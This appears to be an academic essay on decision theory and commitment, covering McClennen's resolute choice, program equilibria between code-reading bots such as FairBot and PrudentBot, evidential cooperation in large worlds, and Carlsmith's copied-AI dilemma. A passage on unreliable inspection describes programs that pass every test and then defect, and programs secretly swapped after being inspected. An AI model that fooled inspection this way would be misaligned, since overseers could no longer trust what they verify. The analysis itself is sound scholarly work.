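In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends resolute choosers, who commit themselves simply by deciding, and contrasts them with sophisticated choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later stage and considers only plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan she judges best at the start and carries it out because she adopted it, even where a fresh assessment of her options would favour something else.

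In the desert, a sophisticated hitchhiker knows that she will not want to pay once she is in town. If the driver is right 99 per cent of the time, her expected payoff without a binding device is $10,000. If she can buy a device for $100, she buys it and expects $988,910. A resolute hitchhiker needs no device and expects $989,010. McClennen's case for resoluteness rests on comparisons like this one, in which an agent who can keep to a plan does better, by her own preferences, than one who must pay to constrain herself or give the plan up.

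McClennen's view requires giving up a principle he calls separability, which says that one should treat what remains of a plan as a new decision problem. CDT agents reason this way when they treat the lift as settled, and so does Wolfgang Schwarz in his reply to Newcomb Insurance. On McClennen's view, having adopted the plan can give the hitchhiker a reason to pay once she is in town that she would not have if she had just arrived by bus. His opponents think that she faces the same options as the bus passenger, and that having got the lift is a reason to be glad she made the plan but not a reason to finish it.

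The arguments also differ in what they need from a commitment. If the hitchhiker signs a bank order in the desert that she cannot cancel, the driver gets the money without any further choice by her, so there is no act in town to be rational or irrational. If she signs a contract with a $2,000 penalty for refusing, CDT recommends paying. These devices secure the lift on every theory, but they do not bear on the dispute with Gauthier because, as Mintoff explains, Gauthier's problem assumes that nobody has the equivalent of Odysseus's rope and sailors, and that nobody can change the incentives enough to make cooperation the better act.

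An altered disposition is harder to classify, because the agent may find herself unable to act against it. Gauthier could then say that it makes no sense to call her irrational for failing to do what she can't. Parfit replies that an agent could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if only her own desires or dispositions stopped her. The former slave who can't bring himself to hand over the coconut may deserve sympathy, but his refusal is still irrational. Parfit's reply also applies to Son-of-CDT. Only its code prevents it from refusing to pay, so a causalist can still call the payment irrational.

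Parfit needs only that the agent acquire the disposition, so drugs, hypnosis or rewritten code would do, and he does not claim that the acts that follow are rational. A CDT agent also needs some such method, because it would abandon a mere resolution once it calculated that breaking it was better. Gauthier and McClennen need only a resolution, but they must also explain why the agent has a reason to keep it. The coconut case is a problem for both if the former slave resolved never to give in to a threat and this was the best plan available at the time. Gauthier gave up constrained maximisation in a 2013 essay looking back on his book.

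Resolute choice also requires the agent to have made a resolution. Suppose that the driver is an old acquaintance of the hitchhiker who finds her unconscious, and takes her to the city only because the driver expects her to pay $1,000 when she learns what happened. She wakes in hospital, having made no promise or plan. Resolute choice gives her no reason to pay, since she has no plan to keep. A Son-of-CDT agent pays if it installed its general policy before the driver got to know it, and an LDT agent pays whether or not it ever installed a policy.

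## Programs that read each other's code

In the cases so far, a commitment reached the other party indirectly, through a copying process, a brain scan or a driver's judgement of a face. Commitment is most likely to work when the other party can read it in full. Suppose two designers each submit a program to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The designers receive 2 each if both programs cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one program defects, its designer receives 3 and the other designer receives 0.

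Economists and computer scientists have studied games between programs that read each other's code since the 1980s, and some now call the field open-source game theory. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, distinguish the prisoner's dilemma that the programs play from the larger game that their designers play, in which each move is the choice of a program. They mean this to apply to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither designer could do better by changing only her own.

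### Submitting a program as a causal act

A CDT agent in the ordinary dilemma treats the other player's move as fixed, whereas a CDT designer treats only the other program's text as fixed, because nothing she submits can alter it. The program's move may still depend on the code she submits, so her choice can cause it to cooperate. She needs no theory about logical connections between agents, and it doesn't matter whether the other designer resembles her. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models, also attributes the credible commitments in these games to the inspection of code.

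With these payoffs, as with twins, installing cooperation is worthwhile if it raises the other side's probability of cooperating by more than one half. A CDT agent puts that increase at zero for twins who already exist, but it can be as high as 1 for programs that read each other's code.

### Unconditional and conditional commitments

The simplest cooperative program, CooperateBot, always cooperates, whatever code it reads. Against DefectBot, which always defects, CooperateBot's designer gets 0 and DefectBot's designer gets 3. Anyone who expects to face CooperateBot does best by submitting a program that defects against it, so two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium.

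An unconditional commitment was enough for an agent about to be copied, because the copy inherited it. Here the other program doesn't inherit the commitment, so to influence the other designer's choice, the commitment must be conditional, rewarding cooperation but not defection.

Tennenholtz's program does this by cooperating if the other program's text is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. It can make the comparison because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. If both designers submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation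 is therefore an equilibrium, even between designers who care only about their own payoffs.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) classes CliqueBot as cooperating on the basis of similarity. Knowing that its opponent is identical gives a CDT twin no reason to cooperate, because its own choice doesn't affect the opponent's. CliqueBot, however, tests whether its opponent's code matches its own and acts on the result, so a designer who breaks the match causes CliqueBot to defect.

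The test is also so strict that two CliqueBots defect against each other if they differ by a single comment or variable name. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other even though they used the same idea. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only the ones she had thought of. Designers who want to cooperate by this method must agree on a text beforehand.

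### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does rather than to how its code is written. It might give its own code to the other program as input, run that program, and copy the resulting move. But when two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on forever, so neither outputs a move.

LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this regress with a program they call FairBot. It cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof must be in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

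Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because mutual defection also seems consistent with their code. If both defected, neither could have proved that the other would cooperate. Slepnev's proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

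1. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.
2. FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable, so the system can prove "if A is provable, then B". From FairBot 1's code, it can prove "if B is provable, then A".
3. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. The system can therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are both true".
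4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

A finite proof about both programs is enough, so neither has to run the other or work through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

Löb's theorem applies only to a statement S for which the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", so it doesn't let the system prove anything at all by assuming that it can prove it. The theorem's proof shows where this condition is needed. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose that L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L, it can prove S. By the condition on S, S is then true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if L is provable, S is true. This is equivalent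 to L, so the system has proved L, and S follows.

The starting assumption is demanding, since a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can also prove S. FairBots satisfy the assumption because their code makes cooperation follow from a proof of cooperation.

If FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so it never gets 0. Against FairBot, a designer therefore gets 1 if her program defects and at most 2 if it cooperates. Another FairBot gets 2, so two FairBots form an equilibrium. They can have different source code and even be written in different programming languages.

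A practical version has to stop searching for proofs at some point, and Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that the result still holds if the limit on proof length is high enough. What a program does when its search fails also matters. Critch and colleagues describe a trusting counterpart to FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. With a limit of ten characters, this program can't even prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

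In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show that when FairBot and this trusting program have the same limit, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must be the one that defects. By the same symmetry, two of the trusting programs defect against each other when the limit is high, because two FairBots cooperate, so a program's apparent friendliness is a poor guide to how well it will do.

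A CDT designer can calculate what she gains by making her commitment conditional. Suppose she believes the other program is FairBot with probability g and DefectBot otherwise. Her expected payoff is 2g if she submits CooperateBot, 1 if she submits DefectBot, and 1 + g if she submits FairBot. CooperateBot is better than DefectBot only if g is above one half, while FairBot is better whenever g is above zero.

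A CDT agent must install its policy before the other program reads its code, just as it must before a brain scan. Arbital's editors point out that a CDT agent choosing a move directly against FairBot still defects, since FairBot may already have moved. FairBot can't prove that such an agent will cooperate, so it defects too.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the higher payoff. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would both cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

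For that test, PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot couldn't rule out that FairBot would find a proof of that statement and cooperate with DefectBot.

The table gives the payoff to the designer who submits the program on the left, assuming that every search is long enough to find a proof if one exists.

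| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against these five opponents, PrudentBot always does at least as well as CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot. CliqueBot does better than PrudentBot only against copies of itself. But PrudentBot isn't the best program against every possible opponent. DefectBot would do better against a program written to cooperate only with the exact text of DefectBot.

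LaVictoire and colleagues dispute that it is a virtue in FairBot not to take advantage of a trusting opponent. They give the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something worse, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

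### Running the other program

Proofs about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible to find, even for someone who can read every number in it. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. With probability ε, the program cooperates without running the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent with its own code as the input and copies the resulting move. The ε chance of cooperating immediately keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

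When two of these programs meet, each may run the other many times, but eventually one of the nested runs cooperates outright. The program that started that run copies its move, and so does each program before it, until both players have cooperated. If ε is 5 per cent, a chain contains 20 runs on average. DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε on average against this program, while a cooperator gets 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium with these payoffs as long as ε is positive and no greater than one half.

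*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other. His program also cooperates with a slightly modified PrudentBot. The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, but Oesterheld's program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The modified version requires only proof that the opponent would probably defect. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs. Designers who choose different methods can therefore still cooperate, as long as none of them requires the programs' text to match.

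With three or more players, a program that runs all its opponents can set off a growing tree of simulations that never finishes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prevent this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes the number of layers of simulation, and each simulated program starts at a later point in it, so the tree has a limited depth. They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Without a shared source of randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

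Selfish learning can also lead to cooperation when each side's behaviour responds to the other's internal settings. In a model by Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player controls one number. Her probability of cooperating rises with her own number and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. Each player repeatedly adjusts her number in whichever direction increases her own payoff. Starting from even odds of cooperating, the players move towards cooperation if γ exceeds

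(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting the other player and S for being exploited. With payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, the threshold is one half, the same as for a CDT designer. Below it, they move towards defection.

Todorov and colleagues set γ themselves in this model, so the players did not have to learn to be responsive. In another version, the players also learned how strongly to respond. Those that started with no responsiveness did not reliably acquire it, although they could have reached the cooperative outcome if they had started above the threshold.

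### Defection and unreliable inspection

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the ordinary game remains one when designers submit programs, so two DefectBots are still an equilibrium. A designer who is sure of facing DefectBot can get at most 1, and she gets that whether she submits DefectBot or FairBot.

Cooperation also depends on the program that a player reads being the one that will run. Suppose a designer can replace her cooperative program with a defecting one, and the inspection misses the change with probability h. If it catches the change, the other program defects. Making the switch is then worth

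3h + (1 − h) = 1 + 2h

which is more than 2 if h exceeds one half. With the dollar payoffs from the twin dilemma, the switch is worthwhile only if h exceeds 0.999. How much inspection the designers need therefore depends on how much they stand to gain from cooperating, as it did for Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

Duclaux and colleagues describe players who have only partial information about each other's programs, such as how they behaved on a set of test inputs. If the real game looks different from the tests, a designer can write a program that passes every test and then defects. When both designers can always make such undetectable changes, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. In their experiments with intermediate levels of information, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain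 and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

LaVictoire and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. The results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the proof searches might take impractically long.

### Rival commitments and the race to commit first

Programs that can enforce mutual cooperation can also enforce less equal arrangements. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure against hostile opponents, which is 1 in this game. For example, a designer might submit a program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time if the other program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. If the other designer accepts these terms, she gets 1.2 instead of 1, and the demanding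 designer gets 2.4. But if both designers submit the demanding program, neither program meets the other's condition, so both defect and each designer gets 1.

The conflict is sharper in the ultimatum game, which Arbital discusses. A proposer suggests how to divide $10. If the responder accepts, the division goes ahead, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Once the offer is made, a CDT responder accepts even $1. But if she can visibly commit before the proposer decides, she can do much better by committing to refuse anything below $9. The proposer would also like to commit, to an offer of $1. The table shows the results in whole dollars, with the proposer's share first.

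| | Responder accepts any offer | Responder refuses less than $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers the least the responder will accept | $9 / $1 | $1 / $9 |
| Proposer has locked in an offer of $1 | $9 / $1 | $0 / $0 |

When the parties disagree about how to divide a gain, whoever first makes a visible commitment gets $9, because a CDT agent who sees that the other side has already committed will settle for $1. Committing first is therefore worth $8. FairBot's designer has no such need to hurry, since her program works equally well whichever designer submits first.

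A simple model shows how the race can end badly. Suppose that neither side can tell whether the other has already committed, and each gives this a probability of s. Committing now yields $9 if the other side has not committed, and nothing if it has. Waiting yields $1, because the other side will then commit. It is better to commit whenever

(1 − s) × $9 > $1

that is, whenever s is below 8/9. At even odds, committing is worth $4.50 and waiting is worth $1. Two CDT agents who both reason this way will both commit, and both will get nothing.

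Arbital's editors suggest a less rigid policy for a responder who thinks that $5 is fair. She always accepts $5 or more, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. For example, she would accept $4 about 83 per cent of the time, so a proposer who offered it would expect to get just under $5. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would then usually reach a deal. The editors acknowledge that they can't derive the fair amount from first principles. A CDT responder who could commit first would also have no causal reason to choose this policy, because committing to refuse anything below $9 would get her more.

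Commitments can also enforce threats. In another of Arbital's examples, the players of a prisoner's dilemma have nuclear weapons, and using them lowers each player's payoff by 100. Player 2 moves after seeing what player 1 does. If player 2's program defects when player 1 cooperates and attacks when she doesn't, a CDT player 1 who reads it will cooperate. She gets 0 and player 2 gets 3, whereas mutual defection would have given her 1.

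### Successors that cannot read each other

Suppose two CDT agents on different continents each build a successor, a Son-of-CDT agent, and the successors will play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each successor would cooperate with a copy of itself made after it was built, or with a FairBot that had read its code, but the two successors defect against each other.

Neither successor's code descends from the other's, and neither will read the other's. As with a twin that already exists, each designer therefore expects to gain 1 by installing defection, whatever the other successor does. Duclaux and colleagues reach the same result from their more general model, in which choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game when programs receive no information about each other.

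The two successors may have identical code because their designers reasoned in the same way from the same premises, and each designer may even be certain of the match. But the match comes from the designers' similarity, and neither installation affects the other. Arbital's rule for Son-of-CDT therefore excludes the match, because neither successor's move is causally downstream of the other's creation.

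Committing earlier would not help these two designers. Before an agent is copied, a single installation would reach both players. The designers never had that chance, because each would have affected only her own successor, however early she committed.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side's cooperation has to depend on the other's, so it is also not enough for only one successor to read the other. Suppose A's program can read B's, but B's program gets no information about A's. Then B's move cannot depend on what A's designer submits, so A's designer does best to submit a program that defects. B's designer foresees this and submits a defecting program too.

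If the successors will exchange code before they play, both designers have a causal reason to install conditional cooperation. They do not need to foresee the particular exchange, because a general Son-of-CDT policy covers any code reading that happens after it is installed. Each designer would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff for a reliable exchange that led to mutual cooperation, since it would raise her payoff from 1 to 2. If no signal can pass between the two sides, both successors defect.

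## Cooperation with distant civilisations and other branches of the universe

If the universe is large enough, it contains civilisations that will never exchange a signal with Earth, and some of their members may make decisions much as people here do. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent can gain by cooperating with them. When she promotes their values in her part of the universe, she gets evidence that they are promoting hers in theirs. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality, using Douglas Hofstadter's word for cooperating because the other players reason as you do. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" to mean any universe large enough to hold many such agents, whether it is vast or has many branches.

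He begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives herself $5. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. Suppose a player who cooperates thereby learns that each of the others is more likely to cooperate, by an amount e. Cooperating is better by EDT's standard when

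19 × e × $2 > $5

that is, when e exceeds about 0.13. With a million other players, it would only have to exceed 0.0000025. Supporters of ECL make a similar point in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, where they argue that a slight influence on each of very many agents adds up to a large one. A CDT agent defects however many players there are.

Agents in different civilisations do each other favours by promoting, where they live, values they don't hold. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value these things. Far away, an art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could easily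 relieve. If each promotes others' values whenever the others gain far more than she loses, both do better by their own standards. This exchange works only for agents who care about what happens in places they will never see.

### Oesterheld's self-modifying CDT agent

Oesterheld considers how much of this a CDT agent could achieve by changing herself. In his example, a perfectly reliable predictor tells her that it will copy her atom by atom tonight, and that she and her copies will play the donation game tomorrow for a thousand times the usual stakes. It leaves her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. She doesn't care about the copies' money, but she has a causal reason to commit, as does any CDT agent who is about to be copied, so she reads the book. Each player then gets $38,000 instead of $5,000, which makes the book worth up to $33,000 to her.

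He adds that she can adopt the general rule that logical decision theorists call Son-of-CDT, instead of preparing for each such problem separately. Oesterheld says that this rule falls short of what ECL requires. It does not cover problems that began before she committed to it, or copies that do not derive from her as she is after committing, so it gives her no reason to cooperate with agents in other parts of the universe. He makes a partial exception for a universe that branches.

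### Branches that have not yet separated

On Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Oesterheld points out that near-copies of a person would then constantly come into existence in large numbers. They would all inherit a commitment that she makes today. He also claims that she benefits, in causal terms, from committing her selves of tomorrow and of thirty years from now to cooperate with each other. A CDT agent would therefore cooperate with many agents who come into being after she commits, and Oesterheld concludes that a weaker version of his argument seems to apply to causal decision theorists after all. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* likewise says only that one can "arguably" recover some similar behaviour from CDT in this way.

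The commitment affects branches that split off after the cutoff for the same reason that it affects a twin copied after that point. It cannot affect a branch that split off the day before the cutoff, even if the person in it is almost identical.

How much she gains is less clear, because her descendants will mostly share her values. If she wants less suffering wherever it occurs, they will want that too, and CDT agents who share such a goal help each other without any commitment. The commitment helps only where the descendants' goals diverge, because each wants things for itself or because life in different branches changes what they care about. The art lover and the suffering reducer have much more to offer each other, but neither descends from the other.

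### A bargain made before the split

Two existing parties with different values can also make a commitment before a split. In an invented example, a quantum event will produce two branches of equal weight, with party A controlling all the resources in one and party B controlling them in the other. A party that keeps everything gets 6 units and leaves the other with nothing. If it shares, each gets 4, because each values the first half of the resources more than the second. Before the event, each party expects 3 units if both will keep everything (half of 6 plus half of 0) and 4 if both will share.

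Both parties would therefore welcome an agreement to share. But once the branches have separated, whoever is in control gets 2 more units by keeping everything, and nothing she does affects the other branch. If A and B each install a policy beforehand, A's policy will operate only in the branch A controls. A's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | B will share | B will keep everything |
|---|---|---|
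| A will share | 4 | 2 |
| A will keep everything | 5 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each raised by 2, so committing to share is again worthwhile only if it raises the probability that B will share by more than one half. If B chooses its policy without learning of A's, A's commitment does not raise that probability. Two CDT agents will then each install a policy of keeping everything and expect 3 units, although both can see that they would each get 4 if both shared.

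Enforcement would solve the problem. Before the event, the parties could hand the resources to a mechanism that will divide them in either branch and that neither can override. A fine of more than 2 units would also work, if someone can still collect it in a branch where the offender controls everything. Without enforcement, the parties need influence over each other. Before the event, each could inspect the other's commitment and make its own sharing conditional on it, as programs can when they read each other's code. Either solution requires contact before the split. A single agent who will branch into both controllers needs no contact, because installing a policy once sets it in both branches.

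The figures would be the same for an ordinary coin toss in a universe that doesn't branch. Oesterheld discusses a bargain of that kind, known as counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

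0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Here the prediction makes the outcome on heads depend on the agent's policy for tails, whereas nothing made B's policy depend on A's. According to Oesterheld, a CDT agent won't commit to paying unless the predictor studies a version of her from after the commitment. He thinks she should commit as long as she doesn't know how the coin landed, even if the predictor studied an earlier version.

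### Civilisations with no later history in common

An agent who commits to a rule today will not affect a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal from Earth. Its members may reason as she does because the same mathematics holds there and evolution posed similar problems, but those causes were at work long before she committed, so the cutoff excludes this similarity. If she cares only about suffering and adopts a rule of promoting distant civilisations' values, she expects to lose 1 unit each time the rule applies and to gain nothing.

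Distance and dates matter only because they affect causal contact. A civilisation that first appears a billion years from now is also excluded if nothing from Earth can ever reach it, but one that will some day receive a probe from Earth is not. Committing earlier would not help with an unreachable civilisation, just as it did not help the two designers on different continents, although those designers could in principle have arranged for their programs to exchange code.

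A causalist who is not certain of CDT may still have a reason to cooperate. Supporters of ECL cite the evidentialist's wager, an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues (2021). If EDT is correct, much more is at stake in a large universe, because one choice is evidence about a great many others. Suppose an agent gives EDT a credence of 1 per cent, and that she would lose 1 unit by cooperating but gain 1,000 if EDT is correct. The expected benefit is then 10 units. This argument uses EDT's reason for cooperating, weighted by her credence in EDT, and involves no commitment. ECL's supporters are themselves uncomfortable with people relying on the wager if they think EDT is almost certainly wrong.

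### One commitment to serve everyone's values

Even agents who accept ECL must work out what cooperating would mean, because agents in different civilisations have different options and may not agree on what counts as doing nothing. Supporters of ECL mention unpublished arguments that this problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, they express the hope that agents can cooperate through a single abstract act. Each would commit, from then on, to do her best for the combined values of all the agents with whom she is cooperating. The commitment must be possible and an obvious choice to many different agents, who must all be in similar enough situations when they decide whether to make it. They would then be cooperating even if one went on to relieve suffering and another to make art.

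This commitment works differently from the one a CDT agent makes before being copied. That agent's commitment causes her copy to cooperate, so she doesn't need their later choices to be correlated. Here, the agents' decisions to commit are supposed to be correlated. An agent who commits gets evidence that others are committing too, but she doesn't cause them to. Without the correlation, she would give up some of what she values and get nothing back. A CDT agent therefore has no more reason to make this commitment than to cooperate directly, and an agent who does have a reason to make it must already accept EDT, LDT or some similar theory.

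For agents who accept such a theory, committing early might also prevent later information from weakening the correlation. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who can predict the players' replies in the donation game almost perfectly. As a player hands over a card marked "cooperate", the postal worker tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She can now learn almost nothing more about their choices from her own, so she switches to defecting. The others hear similar predictions and defect for the same reason. If they had all committed beforehand to ignore the prediction, they could have expected the postal worker to predict more cooperation. Supporters of ECL similarly suggest that some commitments may have to come early, because an agent's evidential influence on distant civilisations could shrink as she learns more about them.

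The agents would also need a way to combine their values. Oesterheld proposes a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, with weights chosen so that all the agents gain equally. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances.

A commenter on the supporters' list of answers doubts that a person can make the abstract commitment. He imagines his future self getting a chance to do something much better for other values than for his own. Taking it would be evidence about what others do in equally concrete situations, but it would not show that he is committed now, or that others in his present position are. He could try to change himself by cruder means, such as spending time among people with different values. But the more particular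 the method, the less likely distant agents are to face the same choice, and he might later find that a mistaken argument had led him to change his values irreversibly.

### Whether the correlations can guide action

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL gives humans or early AI systems any guidance, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

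If he is right, this is a serious problem for ECL, because agents with the same values have nothing to trade. They can even add to the cost. An agent who sacrifices some of her own values gets evidence that others who share them are making the same sacrifice. Suppose that each act of cooperation costs the agent's own values 1 unit and gives 100 units to someone else's, as in Oesterheld's example. Let m be the number of agents with her values, including herself, whom she should expect to make the sacrifice because she does. Let n be the number with other values whom she should expect, for the same reason, to help hers. Cooperating is then worthwhile when

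100 × n > m

that is, when n is more than 1 per cent of m. A larger universe increases both numbers and may leave the ratio unchanged. The argument that many slight influences add up therefore does not answer DiGiovanni, since his doubt is about which agents the influence reaches.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler gives a reason to expect a low ratio, though he credits DiGiovanni with making the same case better. He accepts ECL in theory, but argues that two agents' decisions will match only if they have compatible decision theories, have seen similar evidence and process it in similar ways. He thinks matching decisions mostly have a common origin, just as common ancestry usually explains why two animals look and behave alike. He imagines Alice after lunch playing against either herself before lunch or a stranger from elsewhere in the universe who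 also accepts superrationality. Her earlier self is clearly more likely to match her decision, and also shares her values. Buhler adds that even her earlier self might choose differently if someone put the problem to her in another way or she were in another mood.

Supporters of ECL can reply that agents' values are at least partly independent of how they reason. Oesterheld observes that people on Earth care about very different things, so nobody should assume that her own values are especially common elsewhere. Buhler answers that an agent needs to know the values of those whose decisions match hers, not the values of all superrational agents. He thinks that any matching agents with different values would be an unrepresentative group whose values she could hardly predict. He concedes that the gains might still be large if there are enormously many of them, even if they are a tiny fraction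 of the agents who match her. By the calculation above, she would then have to accept only exchanges at a much better rate than 100 to 1.

The supporters recommend leaving the details to better-informed successors and, for now, favouring actions that help a wide range of values and set one's own back only slightly. They also report that Oesterheld estimated, in conversation, that acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by between 1.5 and 5.

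## Twins who never had a chance to commit: what the reason to cooperate is

It is uncertain whether decisions in distant civilisations match, but the main example in Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* has two players whose decisions match exactly and who had no earlier chance to commit. The authorities copy a deterministic AI system, move the copy far away, and run both in simulations with identical inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each system wants money only for itself, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000.

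The payoffs are the same as in the twin dilemma. A CDT agent defects because no signal from it could reach the copy before the copy chooses. Carlsmith thinks defecting is a mistake, even for an agent that has never committed to anything.

### Carlsmith's argument

The two systems run the same program on the same inputs, so they will choose alike unless a computer malfunctions. If one of them wants certain words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it can write them on its own whiteboard. If someone offered it $10,000,000 to make the two boards differ, it would fail. So only two of the four outcomes in the payoff table can occur, and the system is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The thought "even if he cooperates, I do better by defecting" concerns an outcome that cannot happen. Carlsmith also objects that a CDT agent compares expected payoffs that it could never receive.

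Carlsmith accepts that the copy's choice was settled in advance, but he doesn't think this takes the system's choice away. Suppose the copying took place on Monday and both systems choose on Friday. Monday's program and the inputs to come already determined what each would do. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they will do. An agent in a deterministic world cannot replace one future with another, but it still makes sense for it to deliberate about the future. In the same sense, he thinks, the system can decide on Friday what Monday's program was always going to produce. Another copy, sealed away on Monday and run after Friday with the same inputs, would make the same choice.

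A causalist can also be a compatibilist and still reject the last step. On her view, the system controls its own arm because its choice moves that arm, but it doesn't control the copy's arm, which its choice does not move.

Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that if both systems defect, their code rules out mutual cooperation as firmly as it rules out a mixed result. From the false assumption that this program cooperated, one can prove both that the agent would have received $1,000,000 and that it would have received nothing.

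Arbital's editors answer this kind of objection by pointing out that the agent, while deciding, doesn't yet know which output is impossible, so it can suppose either one without noticing a contradiction. But it can see at once that one program cannot give two different outputs for the same input. They compare this to imagining that 91 is prime. Someone who hasn't found its factors can imagine this, but she should at least imagine it being prime every time, rather than prime on some occasions and composite on others.

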